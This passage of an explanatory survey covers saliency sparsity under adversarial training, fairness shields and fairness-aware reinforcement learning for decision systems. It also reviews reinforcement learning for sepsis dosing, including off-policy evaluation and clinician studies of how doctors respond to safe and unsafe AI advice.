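Researchers have often observed that image classifiers trained on disturbed inputs produce cleaner saliency maps. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain this mathematically in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. If every input can shift by up to $\varepsilon$, the score $w\cdot x$ of a linear model can change by up to $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Training against such shifts therefore favours a small sum of absolute weights, which tends to make many weights exactly zero.

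Suppose two sensors detect a pedestrian, one with a signal of 1 and the other with 0.9, and the car needs a total score of 1 to brake.

| Weights | Largest change if each input shifts by up to 0.1 | Largest change if the total (Euclidean) shift is up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.074 |

Training against small shifts favours using one sensor, while training against the loss of a sensor favours using both. The one-sensor car has the simpler map, and the map is faithful because the car ignores the other sensor. But if the sensor it uses fails completely, its score drops to zero, while the two-sensor car keeps a score of 0.45. Neither car would brake, but the two-sensor car would still register the pedestrian. Robustness to small shifts does not protect against the loss of a sensor, and in this case it makes the loss more harmful.

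Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer, as the data and the network grow and the permitted disturbance shrinks. Their proof covers a close variant of the usual training method. In experiments on larger image classifiers, maps became sparser as the permitted disturbance grew, and even small disturbances made them sparser with little loss of accuracy. Training with a Euclidean bound did not make the maps sparser, which is consistent with the example.

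However, sparser maps are not always more stable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found that robust training usually made maps more stable when the input changed, but could make them less stable under disturbances that left the prediction unchanged. Smoothing the network's internal features helped, and people rated the resulting explanations more highly, though such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

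The maps also do not necessarily match what people look at. Gong and colleagues compared maps with records of human gaze on photographs of birds. The top 5 per cent of pixels overlapped by 33.4 per cent without robust training, and by between 31.8 and 34.2 per cent as robust training was made stronger.

All of this evidence comes from classifiers. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) studied agents in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*. They copied trained policies into new networks while penalising some of the new networks' input gradients. In a grid world, Breakout and simulated driving, the new policies had more readable saliency maps and resisted several attacks better. Woods and colleagues found similar benefits in Beamrider. Both groups penalised gradients directly instead of training against an adversary. Their results show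 that one penalty can improve both interpretability and robustness, but not that robust training in general makes agents easier to interpret.

Robust training can also make an agent's behaviour harder to understand. The detour in Cliffworld guards against a push that an observer never sees and that a clean map of the current inputs would not show. Li and colleagues' robots would allow a more direct test, in which researchers run the same removal tests on the ordinary, plain robust and BAR-PPO policies. If explanations of the BAR-PPO policies were more faithful, a large loss of return could not be the cause, as it could be for the plain robust policies.

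## Fairness across people and over time

Robustness tests usually report an average return, which doesn't show whom the failures affect. A self-driving car could brake in time for people on foot but too late for people in wheelchairs, and still do well on wet roads overall. To detect this, engineers have to measure how the car treats each group separately and choose how many decisions to measure over.

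### Counting decisions by group

Call the groups $a$ and $b$. Let $n_a$ be the number of people from group $a$ that the agent has dealt with so far, and $n_{a1}$ the number of them who got the favourable decision, such as a car yielding or a bank granting a loan. Demographic parity requires similar rates:

$$\left|\frac{n_{a1}}{n_a}-\frac{n_{b1}}{n_b}\right|\le\kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest gap allowed. Equal opportunity uses the same formula but counts only people for whom the favourable decision was correct, such as borrowers who repay.

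Equal opportunity and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose ten people on foot and ten in wheelchairs wait near the kerb, and eight of those on foot and six of those in wheelchairs want to cross. A car that yields to exactly those 14 people has an equal-opportunity gap of 0 and a demographic-parity gap of 0.2. If the demographic-parity gap can't exceed 0.1, the car has to stop for somebody who isn't crossing or drive past somebody who is. Better training can't prevent this, because it follows from the definitions.

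A policy can also treat the groups equally on average and still produce a large gap on a particular run. If a car yields to each person with probability one half and meets ten people from each group, the gap between the groups' yield rates will be 0.3 or more in about 26 per cent of runs.

### How a fairness shield decides

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, designed a component that keeps the gap within the limit on every run of a fixed length. Like a post-shield for safety, it checks each recommendation and can override it. It receives the person's group, the recommended decision and the cost $c$ of an override, but none of the person's other features. The cost could be set higher when the decision maker is more confident, but in the experiments it was 1 for every override.

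Let $v$ be the lowest expected cost of all future overrides, given the current counters. After the last decision, $v$ is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. Before that,

$$v=\sum_{g,r,c}\theta(g,r,c)\,\min\big\{v_{\text{keep}},\; v_{\text{override}}+c\big\}$$

where $\theta$ is the probability that the next person belongs to group $g$ and comes with recommendation $r$ and cost $c$. The other two terms are the values of $v$ after the shield keeps or overrides the recommendation. A computer starts from the final counters and works backwards, as it does for the risks in a safety shield. Only the counters matter, not the order of past decisions, so the calculation for 100 decisions under demographic parity takes about a second.

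### An applicant accepted because of the next one

Suppose there will be four applicants and the limit on the gap is 0.5. The first two are from group $a$, and both are accepted. The third is from group $b$, and the classifier recommends rejection. The final gap depends on who comes last:

| Third applicant (group b) | Last applicant | Gap if the last is accepted | Gap if the last is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
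| Rejected | from a | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rejected | from b | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accepted | from a | 0 | 0.33 |
| Accepted | from b | 0 | 0.5 |

If the shield lets the rejection stand and the last applicant is from $a$, both remaining options break the limit. Rejection therefore has an infinite expected cost, while accepting the third applicant requires one override and adds no later cost, so the shield accepts the applicant.

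The true explanation is "we accepted you because we had accepted two people from the other group, and another of them might come next". It doesn't mention the applicant's merits, because the shield receives no information about them. It also holds however unlikely another such applicant is, since even a one-in-a-million chance makes the expected cost of rejection infinite. The shield would let the rejection stand only if the last applicant were certain to be from $b$. Because acceptance and rejection are equally likely to be recommended, the expected number of later overrides would then be one half, compared with one override now.

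Now suppose that both groups and both recommendations are equally likely. The third applicant's rejection would have stood if one of the first two applicants had been rejected, or if the third applicant had belonged to group $a$. The shield therefore fails counterfactual fairness, a test of whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. It has to fail in a case like this because it limits the gap by taking group membership into account.

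Overrides can also go against the applicant. Suppose one applicant from $a$ was accepted and one rejected, and then the only applicant from $b$ was rejected. If the last applicant is from $a$, accepting them would produce a gap of 0.67, so the shield must reject them whatever the classifier recommends. The equivalent override in a car would be to drive on when the policy had decided to let somebody cross. Engineers could allow the shield to override the policy only to make the car yield. The shield could still meet the limit, because yielding to everyone gives a gap of 0, but it would have to intervene more often, and stopping is sometimes dangerous.

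### The guarantee and its price

As long as the probabilities $\theta$ include every kind of applicant who could appear, errors in them only cause unnecessary overrides and don't weaken the guarantee. This is an advantage over a safety shield, whose guarantee fails if its world model is wrong. A fairness shield for demographic parity needs to predict much less, because it controls the final decisions and can count them.

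However, the guarantee covers only one period. Suppose a company receives 1 application from group $a$ and 49 from group $b$ in its first year and rejects them all. The next year it receives 49 from $a$ and 1 from $b$ and accepts them all. The gap is 0 in each year, but over both years the company has accepted 98 per cent of group $a$ and 2 per cent of group $b$.

Cano and colleagues tried three ways to keep the cumulative gap within the limit at the end of every period. Reusing the same shield worked in 95.7 per cent of runs for demographic parity, but without a guarantee. Recomputing the shield each period from the accumulated counts worked in all runs. Recomputing is guaranteed to work only if enough people from both groups appear, which happened in all runs for demographic parity but in only about half for equal opportunity.

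The experiments used public datasets on income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. None of these tasks is safety-critical, although a wrong prediction of reoffending can lead to someone being jailed. The experiments tested classifiers, not reinforcement learning policies, so the decisions had no effect on who came next. A self-driving car's decisions affect who it meets later. If it rarely yields to wheelchair users, they may start using another crossing, and when nobody from a group appears, the gap is set to 0 by convention.

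Without a shield, the classifiers broke the fairness limit in more than 40 per cent of cases for demographic parity and 65 per cent for equal opportunity. They never broke it with the single-period shield. At a limit of 0.1, the loss in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to 8.7 per cent for demographic parity (in one case accuracy rose slightly) and from 1.6 to 60 per cent for equal opportunity. The losses above 50 per cent all came from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants.

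Equal opportunity doesn't require losses that large. Accepting every applicant satisfies it perfectly, and on German Credit this would be correct for 70 per cent of people, compared with 72 to 76 per cent for the unshielded classifiers. The losses more likely come from the shield's assumptions. The researchers computed the shield as if recommendations to accept and to reject were equally common, which makes rejecting everyone seem as good as accepting everyone. A shield computed with realistic probabilities might lose only a few percentage points.

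### Energy shields and chance

A fairness shield accepts each recommendation until one would make the fairness limit impossible to meet or later overrides too burdensome, and it always overrides that one. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) makes the intervention gradual. Its simplest case is a website that shows each visitor an advertisement from one of two companies. If the companies bid equally, each should get about half the space.

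Let $\mu$ be the first company's share so far. The shield looks only at decisions that would move this share further from one half, and flips them with a probability that grows with the imbalance. One of the functions in the paper is

$$\zeta(\mu)=4(\mu-0.5)^2$$

At a share of 0.6, the shield flips 4 per cent of the decisions that favour the first company. At 0.7 it flips 16 per cent, and at 0.9 it flips 64 per cent.

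A weak correction may not bring the share to its target. If the website picks the first company 65 per cent of the time, this shield lowers the share only to about 0.615, where its corrections balance the website's bias. To settle at 0.5, the shield would have to flip 23 per cent of the first company's placements even when the share is already 0.5, so engineers have to aim it below 0.5. In the long run, it would then override 15 per cent of all decisions, the difference between 0.65 and 0.5. If the website's bias changes unpredictably, the function above still keeps the long-run share between 0.25 and 0.75.

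The short-term guarantee holds only with high probability, and the paper's general formula is very conservative. For a share that settles at 0.5 and should stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the formula bounds the probability of being outside this range after $t$ decisions by $2e^{-t/3200}$. This bound exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, until about 2,200 decisions. The method for designing shields therefore calculates the early risk exactly and uses the formula only for later decisions.

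A version for two groups limits the demographic-parity gap. The researchers compared it with two of the earlier shields on the income, reoffending and credit datasets, over 500 people per run:

| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Final gap | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Same shield reused | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Recomputed each period | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

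The energy shield was gentler only in that its force varied. It made about four times as many overrides as the recomputed shield, which met its own target. However, the earlier shields only had to keep the gap below 0.15, while the energy shield also aimed for a long-run gap below 0.075.

Randomness makes individual decisions harder to explain. If two applicants from the same group arrive when the gap is the same, and the classifier recommends rejecting both, the energy shield may accept only one of them. Unless the operator records the random draw, nobody can later check whether a particular override was legitimate or a deliberate favour, because both would leave much the same record.

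However, the energy shield's probability of an override changes smoothly. When the advertising share moves from 0.60 to 0.61, that probability rises only from 4 to 4.8 per cent. With a deterministic shield, one earlier decision can completely determine the next person's result, as it did for the third applicant. So although the energy shield's decisions are less predictable, an explanation of its probabilities is more stable than an explanation of a deterministic override.

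### Training for return and fairness together

Engineers can also include fairness in the agent's training. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) extends the decision process with a history that records each person's group, the action taken and, where available, whether the action was correct. Often this correctness is unknown. For example, an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them, which makes equal opportunity hard to measure.

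Cimpean and colleagues' agent computes fairness over a window of recent decisions and treats it as an objective separate from the return. A single network takes the desired level of each objective as an input, so people can choose a point on the Pareto front after training instead of fixing the objectives' weights beforehand. They tested the agent on two simulated tasks, neither of them safety-critical. In one, it hired a team of up to 100 people from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. In the other, it decided which credit card transactions needed further authentication.

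In hiring, group fairness reduced return only slightly, because an agent trained for return alone already treated men and women almost equally. In fraud detection, the two continents had different rates of fraud, and the trade-offs were larger. For example, if 50 of 1,000 transactions from one continent and 150 of 1,000 from the other are fraudulent, a perfect detector flags 5 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. To flag 10 per cent of each, it would have to flag 50 legitimate transactions in the first group and miss 50 fraudulent ones in the second.

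Individual fairness conflicted with return more in both tasks, but one of the two measures makes this almost unavoidable. It scores a policy by

$$-1+\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\big[d(i,j)-D(M_i,M_j)\big]$$

where $d$ is 1 for identical people and falls towards 0 as they differ, and $D$ is the difference between the action probabilities $M_i$ and $M_j$ that they receive. The policy doesn't affect how similar two given people are. It can improve its score only by making $D$ smaller, even for pairs in which one person is qualified and the other isn't. The measure therefore rewards treating everyone alike, which is a poor way to hire. Cimpean and colleagues themselves note that an agent that ignores most transactions can get a good but possibly misleading score.

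The second measure avoids this problem by comparing each person's result with those of the five most similar people. Agents trained for return alone also scored lower on it, which is better evidence of a real conflict between fairness and return. But policies trained for one measure did poorly on the other, so the claim that individual fairness reduces return means little without specifying the measure.

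Fairness also depends on the period over which it is measured. An agent that is fair over a long history could still treat a group badly for a month and compensate later. That may be tolerable for authentication requests, but if the bad treatment injures someone, better treatment later can't undo the injury.

### Fairness combined with attention

*Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a system that aims to be both explainable and fair when predicting whether an Open University student will pass a course. A reinforcement learning agent selects 20 records about the student, such as assessment scores, age or clicks on course pages, and a classifier makes a prediction from them. The selected records serve as the explanation. One of the system's four versions uses attention to combine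 the selected records.

To reduce bias, another network attempts to predict the student's gender, age, home area and education from the classifier's internal state. If it can't, the classifier's prediction probably doesn't rely on them. A user sets a number between 0, which weights only accuracy, and 1, which weights only hiding these features. The researchers measured bias by the equalized-odds gap, the largest difference between groups in how often the system correctly identifies students who pass or students who don't.

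With attention, in the version where the setting changed only which records were selected, the gap was 0.1344 ± 0.0007 at setting 0 and 0.1356 ± 0.0176 at setting 1. The difference of 0.0012 is far smaller than the variation between training runs. The gap did not change significantly between the two settings in any version of the system.

With attention, the new system had a smaller gap than the original system's 0.1681. Weighting fairness can't be the cause, because the gap is already smaller at setting 0, where fairness has no weight. In the versions that averaged the records or took their maximum, the original system had the smaller gap.

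The explanations also changed in the wrong direction in the version that averaged the records. Raising the setting from 0 to 1 increased the share of students for whom the agent selected age from 63 to 93 per cent, and gender from 57 to 80 per cent. Hinkenhuis and colleagues describe the changes in selected records as slight and unsystematic, but a rise of 30 percentage points is not slight. They conclude that their extension adds nothing to the original system, and suspect that accuracy dominated the training or that the fairness signal was too weak to change the network.

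The selections were very consistent, with rank correlations above 0.99 between two halves of the test data. An explanation can therefore be stable while the system it describes stays biased. The researchers did not test whether the selected records determined the prediction. A record that the agent leaves out can't reach the classifier directly, but it can still influence which other records the agent selects.

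The study added a fairness objective and a control for it, but the system did not respond to that control. This is a useful warning for other tasks, although predictions about students are not safety-critical and reinforcement learning here only selects a classifier's inputs.

### When the cause is a proxy

Removing age or gender from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because an algorithm can use other features as proxies for them. In the student data, for example, age was related to how people used the online course material. An attribution can faithfully show that an algorithm relied on such a feature without showing that the feature is a proxy for age.

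Suppose a car yields only to people who approach the kerb quickly, because its designers assumed that slow people are not about to cross. Of those who want to cross, 90 per cent of people on foot approach quickly, but only 30 per cent of wheelchair users do. The gap in yielding rates is 0.6, although the policy never uses the information that someone is in a wheelchair. For a slow wheelchair user, the Shapley values depend on how we fill in the unknown features. If half of the people are in each group, they are:

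| Method of filling in unknown features | Score for speed | Score for wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Speed drawn independently of the group | −0.60 | 0 |
| Speed drawn from people in the same group | −0.45 | −0.15 |

The first row correctly shows that the policy uses only speed, but an auditor might conclude from it that the car doesn't discriminate. The second row reveals the link with wheelchairs, but also assigns importance to a feature that the policy ignores. Neither row shows the gap of 0.6, which we find only by comparing the two groups' outcomes.

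Fairness tests that change only one input can miss unfair treatment that depends on another. If engineers replace "wheelchair" with "on foot" but leave the person's speed unchanged, a self-driving car behaves as before and passes. To test counterfactual fairness properly, they would also have to change the speed to what it would be if the same person were on foot. Cimpean and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the causal relationships or simulating them accurately. When people cross one after another, engineers would also have to rerun everything that follows, because a person who crosses sooner changes the traffic for the next one.

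### Can robust training widen the gap?

A policy has to leave a margin for disturbed readings, and that margin may harm one group more than another. Suppose a car brakes when a detection signal exceeds a threshold. The signal is 0.3 for an empty road, 1.0 for people on foot and 0.5 for wheelchair users, perhaps because the detector's training data included few of them. With a threshold of 0.4, the car brakes for both groups but not for an empty road.

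If every signal can shift by up to 0.2, an empty road can reach 0.5 and a wheelchair user can fall to 0.3, so no threshold classifies both correctly in the worst case. People on foot stay above 0.8 and are easy to detect. If training counts every mistake equally and empty roads are far more common than wheelchair users, the best threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The car then brakes for everyone on foot but misses every wheelchair user, even when nothing disturbs the signal, so robust training has raised the gap between the two groups from 0 to 1.

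The result depends on the objective. If missing a person counts as much worse than stopping unnecessarily, the best threshold falls below 0.3. The car then brakes for both groups but also on empty roads, so robustness causes delays instead of unfairness. A detector that responded equally well to both groups would remove the conflict between robustness and fairness at this level of disturbance.

The experimental evidence for such an effect comes from image classifiers, where adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more for some classes of image than for others. We can't use these results to estimate how often robust training makes a driving policy less fair, because image classes are not groups of people and a classifier's outputs don't affect its later inputs. Engineers could measure the effect by comparing each group's return and number of conflicts before and after robust training.

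## Explanations for clinicians choosing sepsis treatment

A policy for intensive care has to learn from records of past treatment, and researchers have to judge it on such records too. This is because doctors can't rerun a patient's treatment with a retrained policy, the way engineers can rerun a simulated drive to compare how each group of people fares. A doctor then decides whether to follow the policy's advice, so an explanation is useful if it helps the doctor accept good advice and reject bad advice.

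Several research groups have studied explainable reinforcement learning for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill the patient, and experts don't agree on the best doses.

### The AI Clinician

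In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a reinforcement learning system for choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor. They trained it on 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston from the public database MIMIC-III. The records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour blocks, with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 states, so that similar patients share a state. Each action combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, giving 25 actions. The reward is positive if the patient is alive after 90 days and negative if not, and returns range from −100 to 100.

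The researchers used the records to estimate how patients moved between states after each dose, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return. Such a policy can combine the best decisions of many doctors, so in principle it can do better than any of them.

On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more frequent use of vasopressors (30 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent). Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations. This is weak evidence for the policy, because a patient with mild sepsis who needs no vasopressor and gets none counts as a match and would probably have survived anyway.

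### Judging a policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy produced. The AI Clinician's designers used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's advice:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the probability that doctors choose an action, and $G_i$ is patient $i$'s return. If the new policy always recommends a single dose, a patient who received any other dose has a weight of zero.

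Suppose 1,000 patients each need two dosing decisions. For 400 of them, the policy recommends doses that doctors choose half the time, and for the other 600, doses that doctors choose a tenth of the time.

| Recommended doses | Patients | Patients who received both | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 400 | 100 | 4 | 40% |
| Rare | 600 | 6 | 100 | 60% |

Six patients now account for most of the weight. If 80 of the 100 patients in the first row survive, the policy's estimated survival rate is 92 per cent when all six survive, 82 per cent when five do and 72 per cent when four do. If the policy is no better than the doctors and every patient has an 80 per cent chance of survival, all six would survive about a quarter of the time, and the policy would look 12 percentage points better than the doctors.

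The longer the treatment, the less likely it is that all of a doctor's decisions match the policy. Over 72 hours there are 18 decisions, and if a doctor has an even chance of matching the policy each time, only about one patient in 262,000 will, on average, be treated as the policy recommends throughout. Researchers can let the policy choose other doses with a small probability, so that near matches count too, but then they are evaluating a slightly different policy.

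Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. Picking the best of 500 noisy estimates favours versions that scored well by chance, so they had good reason to test the winner on other hospitals, as they did. But testing on more hospitals doesn't help if doctors everywhere act on information that the records lack. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* (2021) gives the example of fluid that patients lose through skin and breath. Electronic records don't capture this loss, so a system may recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much.

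### Critics and safety penalties

Jeter (2019) questioned the 2018 results in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and complained that machine learning research in healthcare faced relatively little oversight. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded to reviews of their work by describing the system in more detail in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

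In a later paper, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, the group (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards and counted how often doctors' recorded decisions met the definitions. One definition uses central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid is in circulation.

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Recorded cases of the condition | Share with the unsafe decision |
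|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | no vasopressor, little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, large fluid surplus, high central venous pressure | maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

They then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each unsafe decision and retrained the policy. Doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions in the data. The original policy recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12 per cent fewer than the doctors made.

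The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, and Festor and colleagues conclude that improving safety did not substantially impair the policy. But the two values come from different reward functions and, as they note, the second includes the penalties, so the drop may not mean that fewer patients would survive. Scoring both policies on survival alone would show whether improving safety lowered expected survival.

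The values are also hard to take literally. If returns still ran from −100 for death to 100 for survival, the doctors' policy's score of 0 would mean that about half the patients died, and a score of 99.5 would mean that almost none did. In the Boston records used in 2018, 18.9 per cent of patients died within 90 days.

A shield could block all the unsafe decisions that the retrained policy still recommends, because simple rules about recorded quantities define the four hazards. But some of these decisions may be right. Doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after bleeding around the brain, and they may leave low pressure untreated in a dying patient. A shield would block these decisions too, unless the doctor could override it.

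### Doses with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients shown on a screen. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients under four conditions. In one, they saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The table shows the average difference from doses chosen from the patient's data alone.

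| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendation significantly changed the doses doctors chose, but adding an explanation had no further measurable effect. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. The study also found no clear link between how closely they followed it and their years of experience or attitude to AI.

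The type of explanation may be part of the reason. Each explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned state. This helps explain why the patient belongs to that state, but not why patients in that state should get a particular dose. The list would stay the same if the policy recommended a different dose. It also tends to omit whatever is unusual about the patient, which could be the best reason to doubt the advice. Some doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

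Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that this is a basic form of explanation. They also measured influence on doctors' decisions rather than the quality of those decisions, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. By this measure, an explanation that led doctors to follow bad advice would have counted as a success.

### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice dangerous advice. They used a simulated ward with a patient mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients, prescribing doses before and after seeing a recommendation with four explanations. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six dangerously high or low. They also asked whether the doctor would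 stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse argued for the unsafe dose, two junior doctors who had stopped it changed their minds.

A doctor can refuse a dose and still move towards it. The study measures influence as

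$$\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

A doctor who first chooses a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2, because they moved a fifth of the way toward the recommendation. The score is the same even if they would have stopped the 0.50 dose from being given. In the experiment, influence scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors had first prescribed.

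Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew 962 fixations per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, and nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the sample was too small to show whether this difference was real. Doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

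These results leave open whether explanations can help doctors reject bad advice. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors couldn't use differences between explanations to judge the advice. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether doctors would have stopped as many unsafe doses without them.

Explanations that doctors can check might do better. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports this benefit for chest X-rays, where doctors can compare an explanation with the image. For a sepsis dose, the explanation could show the blood pressure reading that the policy used, so the doctor can compare it with the bedside monitor.

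### Better decisions than the advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice improved doctors' decisions. Five experts set the standard for good decisions by rating every available treatment for six complex cases, and the top-rated treatments counted as optimal. In late 2025, 228 American critical care doctors each treated four to six of these cases, including one without advice.

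The researchers used a system that finds the 100 most similar recorded cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. It does not learn a policy by reinforcement. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of three forms of advice.

| Advice | Optimal treatment chosen | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
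| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid and those who had no advice, but only the first difference was statistically significant. They also did far better than they would have by always following the recommendation. When it was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the recommended fluid and changing the vasopressor. But they also chose the exact recommendation more often than doctors without advice did (26.8 per cent against 8.0), and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good.

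Warnings could also mislead doctors. When the list of treatments to avoid included a good one, the share of doctors who chose a treatment from that list fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

Seven doctors wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. If that is how recommendations help, a simple prompt to reconsider might work as well. The experiment did not test such a prompt, and it compared forms of advice rather than explanations.

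Researchers hope that reinforcement learning will find better treatments than doctors currently use, but when expert judgment is the standard, a new and better dose would count as a mistake if the experts rated it poorly. A trial that measures patients' survival could detect such an improvement.

### Trust, comprehension and correct reliance

Trust is a doctor's willingness to use a system, and understanding is knowing what the system will recommend and why. *Explainable by Design* reported higher trust and better understanding among its participants, but neither result shows correct reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

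Researchers also need to measure both how often doctors accept unsafe advice and how often they stop safe advice, because a doctor who stops every recommendation will catch all the unsafe ones. The reported rates imply that doctors in the simulated ward correctly chose whether to stop the advice in about 171 of 228 cases, or 75 per cent. Accepting everything would have been right in 67 per cent, because two thirds of the advice was safe. The two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful, so an evaluation should weight them differently. To test an explanation, researchers would have to compare both error rates with and without it.

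Researchers could test doctors' understanding by asking them to predict the system's recommendation for a new patient. None of the sepsis experiments reports such a test. A doctor might pass it and still rely on the system wrongly, for instance by following a rule they understand well when the patient's records omit an important fact.

### From experiments to hospitals

The sepsis systems widely used in hospitals mostly warn that a patient may have the condition. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes mixed results. For one system, TREWS, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The groups were not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may come from which alerts clinicians acted on. In an independent test, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected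 only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

Dosing systems have less supporting evidence. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) concludes that most studies of AI-guided fluid treatment are still retrospective, and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

Doctors may also want help where the systems are weakest. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine first steps but more open to it for complex decisions, such as choosing a vasopressor. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) likewise found that advice on straightforward decisions caused friction. Yet when Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated their system on 6,928 past patients, its advantage over doctors was significantly smaller for patients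 whose viable treatments varied widely. For these patients, the estimate favoured the doctors, though not significantly.

### Differences between patient groups

Sivaraman and colleagues compared patients by the complexity and severity of their illness, but their main results, like those for the AI Clinician, include no comparison of the quality of advice by sex or ethnicity. Men made up 56 per cent of patients in the Boston records, but this fairly even split doesn't guarantee equally good treatment for men and women.

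A policy can disadvantage a small group because it chooses one dose for everyone in a state. Suppose a state contains 1,000 patients from two groups that respond differently to fluid:

| Group | Patients | Survival with less fluid | Survival with more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 900 | 80% | 70% |
| b | 100 | 60% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 78% | 71% |

The policy recommends less fluid for everyone, and group B's survival is 20 percentage points lower than it could be. Both groups get the same dose, so a fairness test that compares doses finds no gap. To detect the harm to group B, researchers would have to compare survival under each dose within each group.

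Old records make this comparison difficult. In the earlier off-policy example, six patients received both of the rarely chosen doses. If a tenth of the patients were in group b, we would expect fewer than one of those six to be in it.

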